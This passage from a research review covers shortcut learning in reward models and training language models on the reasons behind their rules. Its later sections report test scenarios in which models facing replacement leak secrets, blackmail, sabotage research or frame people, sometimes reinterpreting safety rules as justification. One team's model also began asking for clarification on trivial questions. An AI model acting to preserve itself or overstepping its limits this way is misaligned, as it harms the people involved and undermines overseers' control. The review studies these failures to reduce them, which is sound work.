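where μ lists the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected answers, and Σ contains the average products of these differences. The theorem states that if a spurious feature has a nonzero average difference, or its differences correlate with those of the features that matter, its weight is "generically" nonzero. More data from the same source only estimates μ and Σ more precisely.

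Suppose one answer in each pair is more accurate and one is longer. Annotators choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time and, independently, the longer one 60% of the time. If each difference between the chosen and rejected answers is scored as ±1, both differences average 0.2, their product averages 0.04, and the reward model gives accuracy and length the same weight, 0.38. The weights stay equal however many pairs the developer collects.

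Now suppose annotators judge only accuracy, again choosing the more accurate answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate answer is also longer in 80% of pairs. Chosen answers are still longer on average, by 0.12, and the average product is 0.6. The solution is a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and exactly zero on length.

The second case is an exception that the word "generically" allows, and an ordinary one, since it arises whenever choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward ignores the spurious feature. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) state that preference training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no wrong preferences. This claim is too broad. Reliance on a feature survives unlimited data if the correlation is perfect,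 if the feature helps to predict annotators' choices beyond what quality predicts, or if the model cannot represent how annotators choose.

In practice, a model may also fail to reach the ideal weights. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on features scrambled by a random nonlinear function. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as they added training data.

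### Training on ties

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and to pick the winner of each at random. The training loss stays the same. If m is the difference in reward between the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

which is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0. In the cube example, a tie could be a large red cube and a large blue one. The weights (0.5, 1.5) give them a difference of 3 and a loss of 1.55, while (2, 0) gives 0.69. Size is the same on both sides, so training can lower the loss on this tie only by reducing the weight on colour.

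A tie between two answers is a form of counterfactual explanation, since it records that the difference between them should not affect the preference. The annotator has to recognise that the answers are equally good but does not have to name the feature that differs. Ties can therefore reduce a reward model's reliance on shortcuts nobody has noticed, provided the tied answers happen to differ in those features. But an annotator who prefers long answers may rate a long, weak answer and a short, good one as equal, and such ties would carry that bias into training.

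When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the neural network's accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to 70%. Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with quality. Ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed and from 74% to 83% when it was absent. When the correlation was intact, accuracy was 92% with or without ties.

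Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same reward, because m is then zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest reward differences. On a similar hotel task with a reversed correlation, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. They made these ties by swapping details they knew to be irrelevant, but how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data remains an open problem.

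### Projecting a trajectory onto a reason

Hwang and colleagues instead ask for a sentence with each choice, such as "because the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, has a trainable network that turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, its embedding. T5, a language model whose weights stay fixed, turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both of the same length as φ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits the embedding into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

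φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.

In two dimensions, let ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (0.75, 0.25). Suppose the trajectory with the large red cube has the embedding (3, −1). Its dot product with ψ is 2, and ψ·ψ is also 2, so φ∥ = (1, 1) and φ⊥ = (2, −2). The two parts of the reward are r∥ = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and r⊥ = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Let the small blue cube have the opposite embedding, (−3, 1), so that both parts are −1. The total rewards differ by 4, which gives the right choice a probability of 0.98, so ordinary preference learning would have almost nothing left to correct, even though half of the difference comes from the part unrelated to the reason.

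ReCouPLe trains the network with

loss = reason loss + λ₁ · [r⊥(A) − r⊥(B)]² + λ₂ · ratio penalty

The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the reason-aligned part must account for the choice by itself. In the example, that part differs by 2 between the trajectories, which gives the choice a probability of only 0.88. The second term requires the remainder to be equal for both trajectories, and its value here is 2² = 4. If training moved the embeddings to (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the total difference would still be 4, but all of it would lie along the reason. The ratio penalty keeps the reason-aligned part from making up the whole reward, since the remainder may hold other useful information about the task.

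A looser version of the second term lets the remainders differ, as long as the reason-aligned parts differ more. Hwang and colleagues recommend it when people give many different reasons, because two trajectories may then differ in several legitimate ways.

These formulas don't tie the direction ψ to size, so the network could place redness along it and explain every choice in a single task equally well. Training on several tasks with opposite colours prevents this. The larger cube is always red in the tasks Pick and Pull, and always blue in Place and Push. All four tasks share the reason "the cube is larger" and therefore the same direction, so if that direction stood for redness, it would rank the Pick pairs correctly and the Place pairs wrongly. A model trained without reasons can avoid this conflict because each task has its own description, which lets the model rank red higher in one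 task and blue higher in another.

### Swapping the colours

The table gives reward accuracy in per cent on comparisons with swapped colours, averaged over three runs. The middle column gives results for a simpler method of using reasons, which adds a loss for ranking the two trajectories correctly along ψ but does not constrain the remainder. The model received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers in the first six rows, and camera images in the rest. All ReCouPLe figures are for the strict version.

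| Input and tasks in training | Test task | Labels only | Reason as extra target | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, two | Pick | 60.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Numbers, two | Place | 82.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Numbers, four | Pick | 70.7 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| Numbers, four | Push | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Numbers, four | Place | 84.0 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
| Numbers, four | Pull | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Images, two | Pick | 16.7 | 29.0 | 70.7 |
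| Images, two | Push | 67.3 | 81.3 | 98.7 |
| Images, four | Pick | 53.3 | 80.7 | 96.0 |
| Images, four | Push | 86.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Images, four | Place | 83.3 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Images, four | Pull | 58.7 | 83.3 | 98.0 |

With numerical inputs and two tasks, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on Pick by 22 points. With four tasks, accuracy on Pull fell and the average rose by only 1.5 points. The gains were much larger with images, where colour is presumably easier to detect than size. The label-only model's accuracy of 16.7% means that it usually scored the cube of the familiar colour higher.

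Increasing the number of tasks from two to four raised the label-only model's accuracy on Pick with images from 16.7% to 53.3%. Adding tasks with different colours evidently corrects part of the bias even without reasons. With four tasks, the simpler use of reasons also achieved more than half of ReCouPLe's gain on every task.

In an ablation, removing ReCouPLe's requirement that the remainders be equal lowered average accuracy with numerical inputs from 87.2% to 72.6% for two tasks, close to the 71.0% from labels alone. For four tasks, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 74.5%, well below labels alone. As in the two-feature example, rewarding the right evidence achieved little unless training also discouraged the use of other evidence.

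Few comparisons need a reason. In the two-task setting, accuracy was 78.3% on Pick and 94.0% on Place when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, and 82.0% and 94.0% when all of them did.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per task, which is the test for whether an explanation merely replaces labels:

| Comparisons per task | Pick, labels only | Pick, ReCouPLe | Place, labels only | Place, ReCouPLe |
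|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| 500 | 62.7 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| 2,000 | 69.3 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 92.0 |

On Pick, the label-only model did worse with 2,000 comparisons than ReCouPLe did with 200. Its accuracy changed slightly as the data grew, but the gap between the two models widened. This suggests the problem was misspecification rather than a shortage of labels, which is expected when colour matches size in every comparison within a task.

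### One sentence, written by a program

A program generated all of these preferences and reasons. In the main cube experiments, every comparison came with the same sentence, so the reason contained no information about any particular choice. The task descriptions already mentioned the larger cube. Hwang and colleagues did not replace the reason with an unrelated sentence or an arbitrary vector shared by all the tasks. Such a control would show whether the meaning of the words matters or only the fact that the tasks share a direction.

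Accuracy on Pick rose from 82.0% to 86.7% with 16 paraphrases of the reason, even though some of them, such as "red cube is larger", also referred to the shortcut.

A second experiment used several different reasons. A simulated arm had to push a puck to a goal, and in training the background colour revealed which trajectory was better. A program chose each reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward where the better trajectory had the largest advantage. When the colours were swapped, adding reasons with the looser version of the method raised accuracy from 36.7% to 79.3% in one task and from 22.7% to 90.0% in another with a wall in the way. The strict version did somewhat worse, as its designers had predicted.

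Real users could give vague or mistaken reasons, or mention only one of several. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and they have not tested the method on a physical robot.

### Length, jargon and flattery

Shortcuts in reward models for language are harder to isolate than the colour of a cube. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of original and exaggerated answers. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and most often about jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

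The source of the bias seems to differ between features. Reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, so a reward model that favours flattery may be accurately reflecting its annotators' preferences. General chat models used as judges favoured flattery in 75–85% of pairs, while people favoured it in about 50%. In the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; the corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%. Across the five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

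Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs, each of which targeted a known bias and marked the exaggerated answer as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Researchers have also added written reasons to preference data for language models, but mostly for purposes other than reducing bias. In *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), a model trained with reasons beat its starting version about 60% of the time after 3,000 labeled examples, while ordinary DPO needed 9,000 to reach the same rate. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains reward models to write a rationale before their verdict and rewards them for matching human rationales as well as human choices. Agreement with human rationales rose from 25% to 37%, but this measures how plausible the rationales are, not whether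 the models rely on shortcuts.

### Scoring stated criteria separately

A preference shows which answer someone likes but not why, so a developer cannot easily see what a reward model has learned from it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, address this by building the reward from criteria written in ordinary language. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a public document that describes how the model should behave. A language model turned it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving feedback that is too harsh. Their experiments used 89 of these. The reward for an answer is

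r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where sₖ is a language model's score for the answer on criterion k. They fitted the initial weights to rankings of answers that a language model had made with the constitution as a guide. A developer can then change any weight by hand, use the new reward to select the best of several candidate answers to each prompt, and train a model on the selected answers.

An explanation such as "I prefer this answer because it admits uncertainty" gives the reason for one choice. The criterion "admits uncertainty" applies to every answer, but it doesn't specify whether admitting uncertainty is good or whether it influenced any choice. If admitting uncertainty always went together with brevity in the data, the preferences could not determine how to divide the weight between the two criteria. A person would still have to set those weights, which would supply the information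 that an explanation would. The criteria make the ambiguity visible and give the person weights to adjust.

The experiment on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, shows why this is useful. Three language models rated the same text on a five-point scale after a user said they liked or disliked it. Praise alone does not prove sycophancy, so the grader also obtained a new answer to the prompt without the user's opinion and checked whether the judgement had changed. For one of the models, Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive even though the constitution discourages it. Nobody could have read this off the weights of an ordinary reward model. Giving the criterion a strong negative weight greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The effect carried over to written arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical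 solutions. Gaebler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors.

To test for gender discrimination, they had models recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a female or male name. They then flipped a growing share of the choices in the preference data towards the stereotype. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became steadily more stereotyped, including when they recommended films, while policies trained with the criteria hardly changed.

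The criteria protect against biased labels because one of them measures whether a model treats comparable people differently, but not which gender benefits. No weight on that criterion can therefore express a preference for the stereotype. Such resistance is rare without an explanation that contradicts the labels. It could fail if another criterion happened to correlate with the stereotyped choice. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that a behaviour missing from the list of criteria cannot be controlled directly and could become a shortcut. They selected answers from a fixed set of candidates, which optimises the reward less strongly than letting a policy search freely for high scores.

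### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when a policy searches freely after one bias has been corrected. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

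Removing a reward for length can make a policy's answers more confident. In the standard set-up, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the original answers, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because cautious answers need more words. With β = 1 and a reward of length plus confidence, each average shifts by that trait's covariance with the reward, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a developer removes length from the reward and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, average length falls 0.5 below its original value and average confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before.

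The drop in trivia accuracy may also have a simpler explanation than overconfidence. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, so brevity itself could have caused some of the drop. Either way, measuring only length would have made the correction look successful.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a thorough test on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the policy's starting point. After training, the correction has succeeded cleanly in one case, succeeded with a side effect in another, replaced one bias with another in the third, and overcorrected in the fourth, lowering quality. Every score computed on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward.

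Telling these outcomes apart requires training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least selecting the answers it scores highest, and then measuring both quality and the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting bias in preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, and another twelve were shown to improve the trained policy. However, the published results included too little about other biases to show that any of the 30 had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

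## Language models taught the reasons for their rules

Some developers write a document, often called a *model spec*, that describes how a language model should behave and why. One example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Gaebler and colleagues turned into criteria for a reward model. Developers usually teach a model spec by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which it follows the spec. But several motives could produce the behaviour in the examples, and they may lead to different behaviour in situations that the examples don't cover.

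### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small example of this problem. Its fine-tuning data consisted of chats that express preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or only a liking for certain cheeses.

They wrote two specs, one for each of the first two explanations, and generated documents that discuss them. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model, on the documents about affordability and another on those about American culture. They call this stage *midtraining* because it comes after pretraining on general text and before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion,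 while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This experiment tests misspecification almost in isolation, because the two copies learned from identical examples and no number of additional cheese preferences could show which motive was intended. Each copy also serves as a control for the other, since any general effect of extra training text would appear in both. In a similar comparison for visual question answering, random attention maps worked just as well as human ones.

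The documents could, however, have taught the two values directly, without the cheese chats playing any part. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats, and these showed the values less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, set a stricter standard. If the documents change what a model learns from the chats, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects:

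interaction = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with the chats, 60% with the documents and 70% with both. The interaction is 70 − 52 − 60 + 50 = 8 points. They repeated the experiment as closely as the published material allowed on six models:

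| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, Gemma's value for American culture is marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. In Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, only the result for American culture held up. Each value comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may not mean much. But the effect is evidently less dependable than the original experiment suggests.

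### A different starting point

The two-feature example shows how earlier training can determine which rule a model learns, and how later training can undo this. Suppose the documents leave the weights at (2, 0) instead of zero. Fine-tuning on the ambiguous data still moves the weights along (1, 3), and they are (2.2, 0.6) when the margin reaches 4. Flipping the background gives a logit of 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, so the model is still right, whereas the model that started from zero had a logit of −3.2.

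But the ambiguous examples keep pushing in the same direction, and once the margin passes 4.5, the model gets the flipped example wrong again. An explanation loss such as w₂² opposes the shortcut throughout training, while midtraining only changes where fine-tuning begins. A real language model is far more complicated, but the example is a reason to check whether the effect of the documents survives further training.

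### Office agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tested whether midtraining makes models safer. In simulated offices, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Such harmful acts are called *agentic misalignment*. The tests were very different from the fine-tuning data, which contained only short conversations with no tools.

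The spec for this experiment gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the percentage of tests with a harmful act that Li and colleagues reported, and the percentage Baines and colleagues found when they repeated the measurement on the released models.

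| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The measurements agree closely. In Qwen2.5, the documents account for most of the improvement. In Qwen3, the examples alone removed most of the harmful acts, and the documents contributed only 3 points in the repeated measurement. The examples also taught reasons, because each answer included reasoning based on the spec. Li and colleagues found that, in both models, the documents combined with examples without this reasoning still did better than examples with the reasoning but no documents.

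By default, a model trains on the documents before it learns to act as an assistant. One of the researchers explains in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the office experiments instead started from finished assistants, to test whether the method would work on models already in use. One reader worried that a model trained on the documents after becoming an assistant might learn to display the described traits without adopting them.

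Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same rate of harmful acts. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning, or about a tenth as many with it. These reductions don't count the documents themselves.

With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful acts with or without the documents. By the test in the first section, the documents were a substitute for more examples, unlike in the cheese experiment, where more examples could not have helped. Li and colleagues point out that harder tests might still show a difference between the two versions of Qwen3.

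### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many sub-rules. The amount of training data was the same for all three. The second and third specs were also equally long, which is a useful control because a longer spec might help simply by giving more detail.

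Adding reasons and adding more detailed rules each reduced harmful acts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs reasons to generalise beyond its rules.

Reasons had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For instance, a model might cite a rule about protecting users as grounds for sabotaging the system that will replace it. The percentages were:

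| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules and reasons | 2 | 0 |

This may be because a rule, like a label, can be ambiguous. Its wording can fit several readings, including some that suit the model's other goals. A sub-rule excludes the readings its writer thought of, while a reason counts against any reading that defeats the rule's purpose. The experiment doesn't test this account directly, and the advantage in Qwen3 is only 2 points.

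### Good conduct and the reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's similar experiments on its own models. The experiments used *honeypots*, simulated situations in which a model could advance its goals by doing harm. The three honeypots gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before additional training, the model took these opportunities 22% of the time.

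They generated new honeypots much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. For a second dataset, they added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The resulting responses discussed ethics more, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Both datasets contained only good conduct, and the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

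In a third dataset, a user facing a difficult choice asks for advice, and there are no honeypots. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's computer security asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explaining that it doesn't know enough about the grid to decide, and asks what caused an earlier blackout. The table shows the average rate of harmful acts on the three tests after each kind of training.

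| Fine-tuning data | Tokens (millions) | Harmful acts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Honeypots, selected for good conduct | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, with instructions about values | 29 | about 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice, questions not rewritten | about 3 | 2 |
| Advice, answers not rewritten | about 3 | 19 |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with a twenty-eighth of the tokens. This shows that the advice required less data, but it is little evidence that the model learned something the honeypots could not teach. Better evidence is that training on advice improved the results of a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour, which covers many situations unlike the honeypots, while training on honeypots did not.

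Reasons alone can't explain that difference, because the larger honeypot dataset apparently contained ethical reasoning too. The kind of situation must also matter. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more varied instructions, but no reasons, to Claude's ordinary safety training, and Claude then improved faster on the honeypots. The researchers think the harmful acts arose mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. If so, part of the problem was a gap in the training data, which examples can fill.

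### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparison changes several things at once. A model that writes under new instructions may give better reasons, but it may also choose different actions, consider more options or word its response more carefully. In the example they print, the response written with the new instructions also proposes documenting the problem and raising it through proper channels. The response written without them already rejects sabotage partly on ethical grounds, so the comparison is between more and less ethical reasoning.

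A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the 3% result to rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values, but the full report describes new responses written under added instructions. Inserting reasons into existing responses could leave the rest unchanged, whereas new responses can differ in any way, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the deliberation alone. Kutasov and colleagues also tried several sets of instructions and reported the one that did best on the tests, which may exaggerate the gain slightly.

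The advice dataset has the same difficulty. Claude first answered each question with instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful acts was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. So the advice format achieved little by itself, and the content or quality of the answers was crucial. But the rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the style, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

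A better control would have the same model rewrite the same answers for clarity and good judgement, but without the ethical reasons. Another would swap the reasons between examples, as Ludan and colleagues did with GPT-3. Even if training on matching reasons worked clearly better, that would not show that the model acts on the reasons it writes, a problem that also affects text classifiers.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Training on chats that displayed the desired traits improved results on all four of their alignment tests, and midtraining on documents helped on most of them. These results are useful support from a second developer, but the team did not compare versions with and without reasons. They judged critique and rewriting to be the most important step in producing the data, but did not test each step systematically.

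Their early attempts show that training data written to teach good principles can introduce new shortcuts. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they wrote examples in which it did so after vague questions. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Because the question was vague in every example, the examples also fit the simpler rule "always ask". The team now searches each dataset for patterns that occur too often, and they suspect that a spec works better if it explains when a trait should not apply.

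Anthropic developed the training, built many of the tests and evaluated its own models. The researchers used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments, but Li and colleagues released models that Baines and colleagues could check.

Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 had blackmailed someone in up to 96% of cases. This is weak evidence that teaching reasons works, because Haiku 4.5 trained directly on honeypots resembling the test and the later models differed from their predecessors in many other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including Claude, still took unauthorised actions in new simulated scenarios.

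### Documents, stories and further training

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, and most have nothing to do with blackmail. However, they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well, so the reasons may not be essential here either.

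OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, includes a control that the Claude experiments lack. The paper follows up on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that training on text about well-behaved AI makes models behave better and that the benefit lasts through later training. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action and another on the same number about systems that choose the wrong one. It then trained both models, and a third that had seen no such documents, to reason about mathematics and code using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

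On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model did best and the second did worst. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had similar averages. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making alignment more prominent to the model. This resembles the result with inverted attention maps, where the wrong explanation worked as well as the right one. The result doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because these documents described AI systems in invented situations rather than a spec with reasons for its rules. But it does show that studies of constitution documents need a comparison with documents that have the opposite content.

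The studies also differ on whether the benefit lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on constitution documents kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers and included no safety training. The benefit may therefore last mainly when later rewards favour the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

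*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces text based on a constitution earlier, from the start of pretraining. The models chose better actions in moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. According to the paper, this suggests that they had learned the constitution's principles as well as its explicit rules, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the text as a whole.

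### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues tested the limits of midtraining in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had, or choose the cheapest crew. Both methods select the same crew in the fine-tuning data. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two methods disagreed. When trained on documents about profit instead, it chose the cheapest crew in 92% of those cases.

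They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favoured the other method. One model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the other model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

This is less strange than it looks, because in the first case choosing the cheapest crew fits every example, while following the charter fits only 98%. The labels are no longer ambiguous, so the documents have to outweigh the training signal, as an explanation must when labels are biased. A developer's fine-tuning data may well contradict the spec in 2% of examples. When Baines and colleagues added equal numbers of examples favouring each method, both learned motives still weakened.

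The office experiments showed the same sensitivity when Baines and colleagues reversed some of the fine-tuning responses so that they contradicted the spec. With the documents, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples were reversed, and to 67%, its rate before any additional training, when 20% were reversed. Without the documents, the rate was already 65% with 2% reversed, so the documents still offered some protection. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

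Li and colleagues had reported a much flatter curve for Qwen2.5. However, their curve starts at about 50% harmful acts with no reversed examples, while their main result for the same training was 5%. A model that starts near its original rate has little room to get worse, so the flat curve is poor evidence of robustness.

Midtraining also transferred only partly to rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. In this test, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter, compared with 19% without them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This limits how much a developer can expect from describing conduct without demonstrating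 it. However, the charter gives hardly any reasons for its rules, so a spec that explained its clauses might do better.

Models can recall and endorse a spec without following it. The GLM-4.5-Air model that usually chose the cheapest crew after the 2% change still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that followed it. In a version with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could recall the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who only asked such models about their principles would not notice that they don't reliably follow them.
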